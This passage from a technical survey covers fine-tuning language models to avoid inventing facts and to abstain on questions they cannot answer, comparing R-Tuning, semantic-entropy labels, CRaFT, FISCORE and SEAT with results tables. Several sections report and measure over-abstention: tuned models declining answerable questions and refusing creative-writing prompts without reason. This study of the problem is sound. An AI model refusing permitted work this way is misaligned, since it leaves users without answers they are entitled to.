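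Relabelling also doesn't stop the decay completely. The share of all questions answered correctly still falls by about 2 points between the early stop and epoch 50, compared with 4 points for the ordinary model. The relabelled model also abstains somewhat too often. Only about 33% of the test questions are Unknown, so at least 8% of the test questions are ones the original model could sometimes answer but the relabelled model declines. Many of these may be WeaklyKnown questions, which the model would probably have got wrong if it had answered.

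Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, offer an explanation of why relabelling works. When a model can't connect a training question to anything it knows, it can still reduce its loss by learning which responses usually go with such questions. They call the best response of this kind a "blind guess". Formally, it is the distribution *P* that minimises

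Σ *L*(*P*, *s*ᵢ)

where *L* is the training loss, *s*ᵢ is the target for example *i*, and the sum runs over the unfamiliar training examples only. *P* does not depend on the question. Their hypothesis is that a fine-tuned model falls back on this blind guess whenever a new question is unfamiliar.

They tested this on Llama 2 7B with multiple-choice questions. In one training set, the correct answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D, and in another they were split evenly between B and C. On unfamiliar test questions, the probabilities from the model trained on the second set drifted towards 50% B and 50% C, whatever the correct answer was.

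Kang and colleagues tested abstention on TriviaQA by training three copies of a model. The first was trained on correct answers to every question, and the second had "I don't know" as the target for unfamiliar questions. The third had the same number of "I don't know" targets, assigned without regard to familiarity. As the test questions became less familiar, the first copy gave more wrong answers and the second abstained more often, while the third abstained at about the same rate throughout. Useful abstention therefore requires "I don't know" targets on the questions that the particular model can't answer, so a trainer can't simply reuse labels made for a different model.

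The same thing happened with reinforcement learning, where the reward determines how a model responds to unfamiliar questions. Kang and colleagues gave 2 points for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one, so guessing at random among four options earned −1.75 on average. Models learned to guess on unfamiliar questions when abstaining also lost 3 points, but learned to abstain when it lost none.

On this theory, relabelling sets the model's fallback response to "I don't know", whereas filtering only removes the examples that would set it to an invented answer. Filtering might be enough for a chat model that already abstains, but these experiments do not show this because they all started from base models.

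### Where the unknown facts are concentrated

With real datasets, it is hard to be sure which facts a model has already seen. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by inventing 3,000 people, each with a birth year, death year, university and major. They used further pretraining to teach Qwen2.5-1.5B the facts about 2,000 of them, then used half of that group as known training material and kept the other half for testing. The remaining 1,000 stayed unknown to the model until fine-tuning.

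The baseline model trained only on known people. For each of four variants, the researchers replaced all the examples of one attribute with examples about unknown people. When that attribute was birth year, accuracy on the birth years of familiar test people fell from 54.9% to 25.2%. Accuracy on each of the other three attributes fell by about as much when its examples were replaced. Accuracy on the attributes that still had known examples fell by about 3 points at most, and accuracy on real questions from Wikidata fell from 19.9% to an average of 16.4%.

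This damage appeared after only three epochs, whereas accuracy in Gekhman and colleagues' experiment was still rising at that point. A number of epochs that is safe in one experiment may therefore not be safe in another.

Dang and colleagues then varied how much of an attribute was unknown, from 5% to 100%. When they kept the remaining known examples, accuracy fell slowly until unknown examples dominated. When they deleted the known examples, accuracy fell steeply even with few unknown ones. Some of this difference may come from having fewer examples of the attribute to train on, but accuracy on the Wikidata questions showed the same pattern. Experiments with real facts gave similar results.

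The overall share of unknown facts in a dataset can be misleading. A training set might contain 98% known facts, with the other 2% all prices for new products. Those prices could do more harm than the same number of unknown facts spread across familiar kinds of question. The trainer should count unknown facts separately for each kind of question, and keep the known examples of any kind that still contains unknown facts.

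The damage also spreads to questions with similar wording. Dang and colleagues trained models on reasoning tasks about unknown people, such as whether someone's birth year is odd, then tested variations of the tasks. The loss was about 2.5 times as large on questions with similar wording but a different meaning as on questions with the same meaning but different wording. They link this to attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token influences the next. Models trained on unknown people gave less weight to the person's name and more to the words around it, so a similarly worded question could trigger the same mistake.

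KnownPatch, a proposed remedy, puts a batch of known examples at the end of the training data, after the unknown ones. When the batch made up 20% of the data, accuracy on old facts came close to that of a model trained only on known facts. Mixing the same examples in throughout training worked less well. Even a 5% batch helped, and so did a batch that left out one of the unknown attributes. KnownPatch is therefore a useful backup when filtering has missed some unknown facts. A trainer who wants the model to keep the new facts would have to check that the model still knows them after the final batch.

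### How to filter short questions and answers

For a dataset of short questions and answers, the trainer sorts the training examples the same way as the test questions, by asking the original model each question under several prompts and comparing its answers with the training answer. The trainer then deletes the examples below a chosen cut-off and counts how many of each kind remain.

The number of answers sampled per question affects both the compute required and the errors. At Gekhman and colleagues' rate of 170 answers per question, 10,000 training examples require 1.7 million answers. Kaplan and colleagues used 20 runs per question. If the only aim is to find Unknown examples, the trainer can stop sampling a question as soon as one answer is correct, which avoids most of the sampling for well-known facts.

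Comparing the model's answers with the training answers also introduces errors. Gekhman and colleagues required an exact match, then read 100 answers that had failed it. Ten were not really wrong, because they paraphrased the right answer or gave it at a different level of detail. Filtering by exact match therefore removes some facts that the model knows.

Choosing a cut-off mostly means deciding which half-known facts to keep. The results by category support keeping MaybeKnown examples, and a filter that keeps only HighlyKnown ones would discard the most useful part of the data. The case for keeping WeaklyKnown examples, which the model gets right only in random samples, is less clear. In the natural mixture they did no visible harm when training stopped early, but a model trained on them alone lost many HighlyKnown facts by epoch 50. A trainer who plans a long run, or who has no good development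 set, has reason to drop them. Sorting the data then takes much less compute, because the model's most probable answer under each of ten prompts is enough to separate HighlyKnown and MaybeKnown examples from the rest.

The main drawback of filtering is that the model doesn't learn the removed facts, so it doesn't suit fine-tuning meant to teach new facts. For new knowledge, *Stick to What You Know* recommends continued pretraining, or retrieval, where a search system puts the relevant text into the prompt. Filtering can also remove much of the training data. In Gekhman and colleagues' data, removing only the Unknown examples would cut 36% of the questions, and removing the WeaklyKnown ones as well would bring the total to 53%.

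### Long answers that mix known and unknown claims

Most answers in instruction data are longer than a place name. A paragraph about a composer might contain ten claims, of which the model knows seven. Deleting the example also removes the seven it knows, and replacing the answer with "I don't know" teaches the model to decline a question it could mostly answer. Kang and colleagues point out that the right target answer would omit the unfamiliar details and keep the rest, but such answers are expensive to write by hand.

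*Stick to What You Know* automated this with a method called Recall Rewrite. A helper model, GPT-5 mini, splits each training response into claims and writes five questions about each factual one. The base model answers every question twice. A claim counts as known if at least two of its five questions get a supporting answer and at most two get a contradicting one. The helper then rewrites the response without the unknown claims, or replaces it with a refusal if too little is left. With Qwen3-4B-Base and 3,468 prompts from Open Assistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers, about 79% of the factual claims counted as known.

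The researchers compared this with other ways of limiting the training data to what the model knows. FLAME replaces the written answers with the base model's own. Evidence Rewrite does the same and then removes claims that Wikipedia doesn't support. UNITcut deletes claims to which the model assigns a low probability. The table gives the results for 500 short biographies requested from each fine-tuned model.

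| Training data | Share of claims supported | Number of supported claims | Biographies declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 36.0% | 5,061 | 4 |
| FLAME | 34.0% | 5,066 | 6 |
| Evidence Rewrite | 42.3% | 3,663 | 6 |
| UNITcut | 45.1% | 5,043 | 3 |
| Recall Rewrite | 56.2% | 2,561 | 252 |

Recall Rewrite produced the most reliable biographies but declined to write half of those requested. In the biographies it wrote, it made about 10 supported claims per person, the same as the model trained on the original answers, and about 8 unsupported claims, down from about 18. It probably wrote about better-known people, which would account for part of the improvement. UNITcut improved reliability less but lost almost no correct claims, so it may suit a trainer who wants fewer errors without more abstention.

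The refusals in Recall Rewrite's training data can't alone explain this caution. The researchers trained three more models with the same 302 refusals, varying only how many of the claims in the other 1,777 answers were known to the model. When all the claims were known, the model declined 214 of the 500 biographies. When half were unknown it declined 13, and when all were unknown it declined 4. This is some of the best evidence that the behavioural account applies to abstention itself, because examples of declining had little effect when the rest of the data demonstrated answering without knowledge. The evidence comes from one model and one dataset, and the answers with fewer known claims were also somewhat shorter.

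Some of the extra abstentions fell on prompts the model should have answered. On two sets of questions about invented concepts, Recall Rewrite widened the gap between abstention rates on unanswerable and answerable questions, from 32 to 40 points and from 27 to 32, and F1 rose by about 12 points on both. On FalseQA, the gap shrank from 45 to 42 points, although F1 rose by about 1 point. The model also refused 30 of 541 prompts in an instruction-following test. Most of the 30 were requests for creative writing, where not knowing facts is no reason to refuse.

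Checking every claim this way also takes many model calls, and the researchers consider Recall Rewrite more useful for diagnosis than for preparing large datasets. Good test questions are harder to write when an answer combines many facts or reasoning steps.

It takes less work to start with text the model wrote itself, which should contain fewer facts it doesn't know. FLAME's results suggest that this isn't enough, since a base model's own answers include claims it made up. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) reports better results when the model also filters its answers. Across three domains, training on the answers it judged to be true often produced more factual text than training on correct reference answers, even when the model had filtered the reference answers in the same way.

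Kang and colleagues used reinforcement learning instead of rewriting the answers. A reward model scored each biography or plot summary, giving 2 points for every true fact and −3 for every false one, so leaving out a doubtful detail scored better than getting it wrong. But a reward model also falls back on a default guess when the input is unfamiliar, and if its unfamiliar training examples carry high scores, it will reward invented details. They therefore trained it on graded answers sampled from the same base model, whose attempts at unfamiliar subjects were mostly wrong and so received low scores. The average share of true facts rose from 47% after ordinary SFT to 64% for biographies, and from 45% to 80% for plots. The number of true facts stated did not fall.

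## Teaching the model to say "I don't know" during fine-tuning

When Gekhman and colleagues relabelled unknown questions with "I don't know", their model avoided about five wrong answers for each correct one it lost. Refusal-aware tuning uses this relabelling as a training method. Versions of the method differ mainly in how they identify questions the model can't answer. Most of them make the model decline many questions it could have answered. The evidence conflicts on whether the learned caution carries over to new subjects.

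### R-Tuning, from question to training label

The method took its usual form in 2023 with *R-Tuning*, which adds two steps before ordinary SFT. First, the model answers every question in the training set once. Questions where its answer matches the dataset's go into a "certain" set, and the rest go into an "uncertain" set. The trainer then adds a statement of certainty or uncertainty to each example, depending on its set.

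If the model answers "Maryland" to the question "Where is Benedict located?", and the correct answer is "Hubbard County", the question goes into the uncertain set because the answers don't match. Its training text consists of the question, the correct answer, the follow-up "Are you sure you accurately answered the question based on your internal knowledge?" and the words "I am unsure". If the model had answered "Hubbard County", the text would have ended with "I am sure". Training then uses next-token prediction, and the loss covers the answer and the statement of certainty but not the question.

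In use, the tuned model first answers a question. The system then appends the follow-up and the words "I am", and uses the probability of "sure" as part of its measure of the model's confidence in the answer. A developer can withhold answers that the model labels "unsure".

The uncertain examples still contain the correct answer, so this version trains the model on facts it doesn't know. The experiments used one epoch of training, which probably limits the harm. *R-Tuning* also describes a version that replaces the answer with "I don't know". Several later papers use that version as their "R-Tuning" baseline, so a poor result for that baseline may not apply to the original.

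The experiments used base models with 3 to 13 billion weights. The researchers trained them on half the domains in ParaRel, which asks about relations between things, and half the domains in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many academic subjects. They then tested the models on both halves of each dataset and scored them by average precision. To calculate it, they ranked the answers from most to least confident, found the share of answers that were correct down to each correct answer, and averaged those shares. A random ranking scores about the same as the model's accuracy.

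| Dataset | Model | Training domains: R-Tuning | Training domains: ordinary SFT | Other domains: R-Tuning | Other domains: ordinary SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | OpenLLaMA 3B | 93.2 | 92.9 | 69.4 | 68.4 |
| ParaRel | LLaMA 7B | 93.6 | 93.3 | 74.6 | 78.1 |
| ParaRel | LLaMA 13B | 94.4 | 94.0 | 77.3 | 64.1 |
| MMLU | OpenLLaMA 3B | 25.0 | 24.2 | 24.8 | 26.1 |
| MMLU | LLaMA 7B | 59.1 | 58.2 | 68.7 | 66.4 |
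| MMLU | LLaMA 13B | 68.9 | 51.9 | 77.4 | 67.4 |

The large gains all come from the 13B model. Elsewhere the difference is at most a few points, and ordinary SFT did better in two of the six comparisons on other domains. The 3B model's MMLU scores are about the same as random guessing among four options. Average precision also rises when a model gets more answers right, so these results only partly measure how well the model distinguishes questions it can answer from those it can't.

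### Deciding which questions count as unknown

A single answer is an unreliable test of knowledge. On a four-option question, a lucky guess would get the label "I am sure".

*R-Tuning* includes a variant that uses agreement between samples instead. The model answers each question 10 times, and the trainer computes the entropy of the answers, which is zero when they are all the same and rises as they spread out. The trainer then labels the half of the questions with the highest entropy "unsure". This doesn't require correct answers, but the fixed share is arbitrary, because half of the questions will get "unsure" labels even if the model knows 80% of them. The variant improved average precision in all six comparisons on ParaRel and in two of six on MMLU.

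Training on these uncertainty labels also worked better than sampling several answers at inference time and measuring their agreement. In that comparison, a model with ordinary SFT answered each test question 10 times, and the share of the most common answer served as its confidence. The model trained on the labels scored higher in all 12 comparisons and doesn't need repeated sampling to estimate its confidence.

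Entropy over strings of text has an obvious problem with longer answers. "The capital of France is Paris" and "Paris is France's capital" count as different answers, although they agree. Tjandra, Razzak and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Appropriately Abstain with Semantic Entropy*, group the sampled answers by meaning before computing the entropy. Two answers belong to the same group if a second language model judges that each implies the other. For *M* samples, with *m*ᵢ of them in group *i*, the semantic entropy is

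SE = −Σ (*m*ᵢ / *M*) × ln(*m*ᵢ / *M*)

If ten answers split evenly between those two sentences about Paris, the entropy over wordings is 0.69 but the semantic entropy is 0. If ten answers about Benedict name four different places 4, 3, 2 and 1 times, the semantic entropy is 1.28. With a threshold of 1, the target for the Benedict question becomes "I don't know the answer", and the target for the Paris question is the model's own answer at a low sampling temperature.

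The training targets come from the model itself, so training adds no new facts. But when the model gives the same wrong answer ten times, semantic entropy is zero, and the method trains it to repeat the mistake.

Tjandra and colleagues tested the method on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, usually with 2,000 training questions from one of four datasets. Their score measures distance from a perfect model:

distance = √((*W*² + (*N* − *C*)²) / 2*N*²)

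where *N* is the number of questions, *C* the number the model answers correctly and *W* the number it answers wrongly. A perfect model scores 0 and one that always abstains scores 0.71. For a model that answers everything, the distance equals its error rate.

| Answers and test data | Original model | One wrong answer (R-Tuning) | Entropy over wordings | Semantic entropy, small judge | Semantic entropy, large judge |
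|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, training dataset | 0.467 | 0.469 | 0.438 | 0.427 | 0.428 |
| Short, other datasets | 0.525 | 0.508 | 0.485 | 0.482 | 0.473 |
| Full sentence, training dataset | 0.380 | 0.399 | 0.521 | 0.411 | 0.364 |
| Full sentence, other datasets | 0.425 | 0.438 | 0.541 | 0.432 | 0.406 |

For short answers, tuning with entropy over wordings did almost as well as tuning with semantic entropy. For full-sentence answers, tuning with entropy over wordings did much worse than no tuning, and semantic entropy helped only when a 70-billion-parameter model was the judge. R-Tuning scored worse than the original model in three of the four settings.

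The comparison gives the entropy methods some advantage, because the researchers tried nine thresholds for each and kept the one that scored best on held-out questions, while R-Tuning had no threshold to adjust. Choosing the threshold also requires some questions with known answers, so the method still needs some labels, though fewer.

### Training only on the clear cases

*Purging the Gray Zone*, from April 2026, takes its signal from the model's internal activations. The researchers had a model answer 10,000 questions from TriviaQA and sorted them by whether the answer was right. On these they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses the final layer's activations at the last token of the question to predict whether the model will answer correctly. The probe amounts to a flat boundary in the space of activations. A question with activations *x* lies at a distance from it of

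*d*(*x*) = |*w* · *x* + *b*| / ‖*w*‖

where *w* and *b* are the probe's fitted weights. Far from the boundary, known and unknown questions separate well. Near it they overlap, and the researchers call this region the gray zone. For the tenth of questions nearest the boundary, the probe's AUROC was below 0.6, close to chance.

They then applied the probe to the rest of the TriviaQA training questions and kept only the 25% farthest from the boundary. They left the correct answers in place for questions on the known side and replaced the answers on the unknown side with "I don't know". This probe uses activations from before the model starts to answer, so labelling these questions requires no sampling. Another version uses activations from after the answer, and neither version was consistently better.

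The researchers measure reliability as the harmonic mean of two F1 scores, one for answering the questions that the original model got right and one for abstaining on those it got wrong. The table compares R-Tuning, the probe's labels on unfiltered questions, and the probe's labels on filtered questions.

| Test questions | Llama 3 8B: R-Tuning | Llama 3 8B: probe | Llama 3 8B: probe and filter | Qwen3 8B: R-Tuning | Qwen3 8B: probe | Qwen3 8B: probe and filter |
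|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 74.4 | 75.7 | 77.1 | 75.0 | 73.3 | 77.6 |
| Natural Questions | 58.7 | 62.5 | 64.0 | 58.7 | 59.4 | 61.6 |
| SciQ | 63.5 | 64.5 | 68.3 | 59.3 | 58.5 | 59.8 |
| SimpleQA | 25.4 | 22.6 | 30.7 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.7 |

Filtering gave the best score in every row, 0.5 to 5.3 points above R-Tuning. Distance from the boundary seems to matter. With equally large training sets, Qwen3's reliability on TriviaQA was 77.6 when it was trained on data from the far part of the range, 74.6 from the middle and 73.2 from the near part. Keeping too little data also hurt reliability, which fell to 68.1 with only the farthest 6.25%.

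Dropping doubtful questions helps even with a cruder way of finding them than a probe. Qwen3 scored 76.2 on TriviaQA and 60.0 on Natural Questions (a set of real search queries) when trained only on questions that it had answered correctly in all ten attempts or in none. This gave a little under half of the filter's gain over R-Tuning.

However, the reliability score can rise even when the model gives far fewer correct answers. In one test where the prompt included a passage containing the answer, the untuned model got 71.2% of the questions right and 28.8% wrong. Tuning on the probe's unfiltered labels gave 67.3% right and 13.0% wrong. With the filter, the model got 51.5% right and 9.2% wrong, so it lost about four correct answers for each further mistake it avoided. Its reliability score still rose slightly, from 61.0 to 61.8.

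### Why tuned models decline too much

The main failure of refusal-aware tuning is over-abstention, where the model declines questions it could have answered. *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment by Cheng and colleagues in which relabelling the training data according to whether the model answered correctly cut the share of TriviaQA questions it got right from about 45% to 29%. The paper attributes such losses to two conflicts in the training labels.

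Zhu and colleagues use the term "static conflict" for cases where similar questions get opposite labels. Suppose a model knows where one small town is but not where another is. The two questions may have nearly identical activations, yet fine-tuning trains the model to answer one and abstain on the other. If the model can't tell them apart, it may learn to decline both. To measure this, they compared the activations of each question labelled "I don't know" with those of its nearest neighbour among the known questions. A significant share of these pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.97, where 1 means the activations point in exactly the same direction.

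Dynamic conflict arises because the labels reflect what the model could answer before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on some facts can help a model retrieve others, so partway through the run it may become able to answer a question labeled "I don't know". The rest of the run still trains it to decline that question. Later updates can also make labels outdated, but dynamic conflict happens within a single run.

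To see how often this happens, Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on questions it already answered correctly and with high certainty, which they call rehearsal training. On MMLU, the copy improved on 69% of the questions where the original had given the right option a probability below 0.5. On TriviaQA, the corresponding share was between 12% and 23%, depending on how many questions they trained on. The MMLU figure overstates the problem, because any rise in probability counts as an improvement, even one from 0.25 to 0.26 that leaves the answer wrong.

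The proposed remedy, CRaFT (Certainty Represented Knowledge Flow), chooses the training examples in two steps. It first discards the unknown questions on which the rehearsed copy improved. It then ranks the remaining questions by certainty, which for open questions means how similar the model's ten sampled answers are. Certainty changes more gradually than correctness between similar questions, so it should separate known from unknown questions better. CRaFT keeps the known questions with the highest certainty and the unknown ones with the lowest, which it relabels "I don't know". The model therefore gets few examples of abstaining where it is confidently wrong, and those mistakes may be the hardest for users to notice.

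The table shows the percentages of correct and wrong answers for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Most of the remaining responses are abstentions. The fine-tuned models in the MMLU and ARC-Challenge (school science questions) rows were trained on MMLU, and those in the other two rows were trained on TriviaQA. "Prompt only" is the untuned model, instructed to say "I don't know" when it doesn't know.

| Test questions | Original: correct / wrong | Prompt only: correct / wrong | Relabelled by correctness: correct / wrong | CRaFT: correct / wrong |
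|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 66.8 / 33.1 | 50.0 / 17.0 | 63.9 / 21.6 | 53.3 / 9.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | 80.6 / 19.5 | 65.3 / 14.4 | 79.4 / 16.2 | 74.1 / 12.7 |
| TriviaQA | 66.8 / 33.2 | 53.9 / 20.8 | 45.4 / 13.2 | 43.5 / 10.9 |
| Natural Questions | 40.3 / 59.7 | 31.1 / 38.6 | 17.2 / 25.6 | 19.0 / 27.5 |

CRaFT made fewer mistakes than plain relabelling in most cases. But it also gave fewer correct answers in seven of eight comparisons across the two models that Zhu and colleagues tested, which is odd for a method meant to reduce over-abstention.

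Zhu and colleagues nevertheless report an improvement, because their score puts a high price on mistakes. It works out as

score = *C* − *W* × (*C*₀ / *W*₀)

where *C* and *W* are the tuned model's percentages of correct and wrong answers and *C*₀ and *W*₀ are the original's. On MMLU, each wrong answer costs as much as two correct ones earn, and CRaFT raises the score from 20.4 to 34.0. If a mistake cancelled out just one correct answer, plain relabelling would score 42.3 and CRaFT 43.7. Whether CRaFT is worth the extra training run therefore depends on how harmful a wrong answer is in the application.

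The proportion of "I don't know" examples may matter as much as either conflict. Zhu and colleagues trained all their relabelled models on four "I don't know" examples for every ordinary one. *Purging the Gray Zone* held the training set at 20,000 questions and varied the share that kept their answers. As that share rose, the model gave more correct answers but also more wrong ones. If a model declines too often, its trainer can therefore start by adding questions it can answer, and use a development set to check how many more wrong answers it gives.

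### Rewards in place of labels

Preference training can also teach abstention. *Purging the Gray Zone* lists several studies that use DPO to train models to prefer admitting uncertainty over giving a wrong answer to an unknown question. Unlike SFT, this shows the model the particular mistake to avoid.

Reinforcement learning instead rewards the model's own sampled responses. In *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, from October 2025, the model answers each question ten times and marks each answer "sure" or "unsure". The method, FISCORE, groups the answers by meaning. It gives a confidence reward to a "sure" answer if at least five of the ten answers share its meaning, and to an "unsure" answer if fewer than five do. If six answers place Benedict in Maryland and one correctly places it in Hubbard County, the model gets this reward for marking the Maryland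 answers "sure" and the Hubbard County answer "unsure".

A separate reward for correct answers is meant to counter this. It also prevents a simpler failure. Without it, the model learned to give low-confidence wrong answers marked "unsure" and abstained on almost everything. On the kind of questions used in training, FISCORE was less reliable than R-Tuning, scoring 74.3 against 79.0 for Llama 3 8B and 76.6 against 82.7 for Qwen2.5 7B. It did better than R-Tuning on other datasets.

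In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) directly reward the decision to answer or abstain. Their prompt states a threshold *t*. A correct answer earns 1 − *t*, a wrong answer earns −*t*, and an abstention earns 0. These are the rewards from Moon's experiments, with *t* subtracted from each.

They trained Qwen3-14B with four versions of this method, three times each, on 504 TriviaQA questions per run. The versions differed in how many responses they compared at once, whether each question appeared with one threshold or three, and whether the reward used the stated threshold or always 0.75. None of these choices made a reliable difference. The better version in each comparison varied between repeated runs, and all three 99% confidence intervals included zero.

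The models learned to abstain more, but the threshold barely affected how often they abstained. Raising it from 0.65 to 0.85 lowered the share of questions answered by about 2 percentage points, whether or not the reward depended on the threshold. This may be partly due to the training method, in which the learning signal for each response is its reward minus the average reward of the other responses in its group. If every response in a group is an answer, the threshold lowers all their rewards equally and cancels out, so the model can learn what the threshold means only from groups that contain both answers and abstentions.

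Terven and colleagues had more success with a separate selector. They left the answering model unchanged and trained a LoRA adapter to judge, from the question and a proposed answer, whether the answer is correct. The table compares the selector with the best-scoring of the four reinforcement-learning versions and with a filter that uses the original model's own P(True), adjusted on questions with known answers. The scores are averages over thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85.

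| Method | TriviaQA: score | TriviaQA: questions answered | TriviaQA: answers that were wrong | Natural Questions: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, threshold in the prompt | −0.141 | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.279 |
| Reinforcement learning, best version | +0.009 | 27.6% | 22.1% | −0.023 |
| P(True) filter | +0.024 | 20.2% | 23.0% | −0.031 |
| Learned selector | +0.042 | 30.9% | 14.5% | −0.012 |
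| Always abstaining | 0 | 0% | – | 0 |

The three selector runs took 1.9 hours in total, compared with 23.7 hours for the twelve reinforcement-learning runs. Those twelve runs were small for reinforcement learning, and Terven and colleagues don't conclude that the approach can't work. Kang and colleagues had already taught a model to abstain using a simpler reward. But for someone with one machine and a fixed set of questions, the selector is the better-supported choice, and it can't damage the answering model because it doesn't change that model's weights. On Natural Questions, however, the selector did slightly worse than never answering.

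### Whether the caution transfers

Wen and colleagues' survey describes studies where refusal-aware tuning improved abstention and one where it transferred poorly to other domains and models. The papers disagree partly because they measure transfer in different ways.

*R-Tuning* is the main source for the optimistic view. Besides testing on held-out domains, it trained models on a mixture of five datasets and tested them on HaluEval, which was not in the mixture. The R-Tuning models had higher average precision there than models trained with ordinary SFT. The paper concludes that declining unknown questions is a general skill that improves with more varied training.

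The semantic-confidence experiments had less favourable results. The models were trained only on ParaRel, whose questions have a narrow fill-in-the-blank format. The table gives reliability scores for Llama 3 8B, and the last column gives the percentage of TriviaQA questions it answered correctly. Before tuning, it answered 68.4% correctly.

| Method | ParaRel (training) | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | SciQ | TriviaQA: correct answers |
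|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with examples of abstention, no tuning | 63.2 | 44.5 | 53.0 | 54.5 | 55.3% |
| R-Tuning | 79.0 | 49.5 | 43.5 | 39.5 | 26.3% |
| Semantic-entropy labels, SFT | 76.6 | 47.7 | 40.0 | 31.0 | 24.0% |
| Semantic-entropy labels, reinforcement learning | 73.9 | 65.0 | 49.5 | 57.0 | 47.3% |
| FISCORE | 74.3 | 70.8 | 61.3 | 62.3 | 61.7% |

R-Tuning's reliability fell by about 30 points or more on all three other datasets. On two of them, a prompt with a few examples of abstention, which requires no training, did better than R-Tuning. The model seems to have carried over mostly a tendency to decline questions, since it gave fewer than half as many correct answers on TriviaQA as before.

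The training method affected transfer too. Two of the models used semantic entropy to decide which questions to decline, but the one trained with reinforcement learning scored 17 points higher on TriviaQA than the one trained with SFT. Reinforcement learning could have preserved more of the original model's behaviour because it trains the model on its own responses, or because the objective in this case also penalised drift from the original model. The experiment doesn't isolate the reason.

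More varied training questions may also help SFT. *Purging the Gray Zone* applied R-Tuning to the same Llama model using general trivia from TriviaQA, and the model scored 58.7 on Natural Questions and 63.5 on SciQ. After training on ParaRel, it scored 43.5 and 39.5. The ParaRel scores come from another paper that grades answers differently, so the comparison is rough, but it agrees with the result from R-Tuning's mixture of five datasets.

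Variety isn't enough on its own, though. Zhu and colleagues also trained on TriviaQA and tested on Natural Questions. After training on data relabelled by correctness, their Llama 3 model declined more than half of the questions, yet only 40% of its remaining answers were right, the same share as when the original model answered everything. The original model would have done as well by declining questions at random. The training may still have taught some selectivity, because ordinary fine-tuning on the same data reduced the share of right answers to about 30%. With an instruction to abstain and no tuning, 45% of the original model's answers were right, and it gave nearly twice as many correct answers as the model trained on relabelled data.

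A new base model needs its own labels, and the benefit may change, as it did between the 3B and 13B models in *R-Tuning*. The method also does poorly when the model is supposed to learn the facts it doesn't know.

A trainer who relabels a narrow dataset should therefore add questions the model can and can't answer from other subjects users are likely to ask about, and reserve further subjects for testing. Those tests should include the untuned model with an instruction to abstain when unsure. This baseline takes almost no extra work, and in several of these experiments it beat the tuned models outside their training data.

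## Adding new facts without losing abstention

A company may want a model to learn its own contracts but still admit ignorance about other companies' contracts. Filtering and relabelling don't suit this goal, and ordinary fine-tuning puts both old facts and abstention at risk. Gekhman and colleagues found that models make more mistakes on old facts as they learn new ones. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter* (2025) reports that models taught new facts through LoRA become less able to express uncertainty and sometimes favour the most common answers.

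The SEAT method protects abstention, while self-distillation protects the facts a model already knows. Both penalise the model when its outputs drift from those of a frozen reference model, but they use different reference models and apply the penalty to different questions.

### How SEAT works

Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025) introduced Sparse Entity-Aware Tuning (SEAT) in a workshop paper, *Don't Make It Up*, and revised it in 2026. SEAT restricts which weights can change and adds a penalty on how the model answers questions about invented names.

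SEAT's first component freezes about 80% of the model's weights, chosen at random. The remaining 20% are scattered throughout the model and train as usual. An 8-billion-weight model still has about 1.6 billion trainable weights, far more than with LoRA.

The reasoning behind this is based on representational drift. A chat model's internal activations differ between questions it has grounds to answer and questions it doesn't. If fine-tuning shifts the activations far enough, the two groups overlap and the model stops declining to answer. Changing fewer weights should shift the activations less. Shen and colleagues prove that, at the same learning rate, freezing weights can lower, but not raise, the upper limit on how far one training step moves the activations.

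But their experiments used a higher learning rate for sparse fine-tuning than for full fine-tuning, twice as high for Llama and three times as high for Qwen. A random 20% of the weights carries about √0.2, or 0.45, of the gradient's length, so the limit is about 0.9 times that of full fine-tuning for Llama and 1.3 times for Qwen. The proof therefore doesn't explain the benefit in these experiments, and the case for freezing rests on the measured results.

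The second component relies on the model treating familiar and unfamiliar names differently. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) give evidence for this. They used sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activations into simpler features, to find directions that correspond to known and unknown entities. By changing the activations along these directions, they could make a model decline questions about entities it knew, or invent facts about entities it would otherwise have declined to discuss.

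SEAT is designed to preserve this distinction for questions that resemble the new facts. Suppose the training data includes the question "What was the address of Wnzatj SAS in the contract with Jzrcws SA?", with the answer "941 Tncnje Way". SEAT copies the example and replaces only the subject, Wnzatj SAS, with another random name of the same type, such as Qorvmb SAS. Fine-tuning gives the model no information about Qorvmb SAS, so its response to the copy should not change.

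SEAT measures any change with the KL divergence between the original model's next-token probabilities and those of the model in training. When Shen and colleagues asked the original Llama about Wnzatj SAS, its reply began "I apologize". Suppose that for the Qorvmb question it gives "I" a 98% probability as the first token of the reply. If the model in training gives "I" only 10%, because it now tends to start with a street number, the divergence at that token is at least

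0.98 × ln(0.98 / 0.10) + 0.02 × ln(0.02 / 0.90) = 2.16

If it still gives "I" 90%, the same calculation gives 0.05. The full training objective is

loss = *L* + γ × *D*

where *L* is the ordinary next-token loss on the real examples, *D* is the average KL divergence on the copies with swapped names, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. Shen and colleagues used γ = 1 throughout.

The loss is low only if the model gives the address for Wnzatj SAS and still responds with an apology for Qorvmb SAS. A model that generally answered contract questions with an address would keep the first term low but not the second, so the answer has to depend on the name. The penalty has to use the swapped question because the reference model also responds to the original question with an apology, and a penalty there would work against learning the address.

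### How much abstention SEAT preserved

Shen and colleagues trained Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on three datasets: PISTOL, the 400 questions about invented contracts; TOFU, 4,000 questions about 200 invented authors; and a set of questions about news more recent than the models' training data. They ran each experiment three times.

Twenty people judged the fine-tuned models' replies to questions the models could not answer. A reply passed if it clearly admitted ignorance and referred to what the question asked about, so a bare "I don't know" failed. The table shows the share of replies that passed after Llama was trained on PISTOL.

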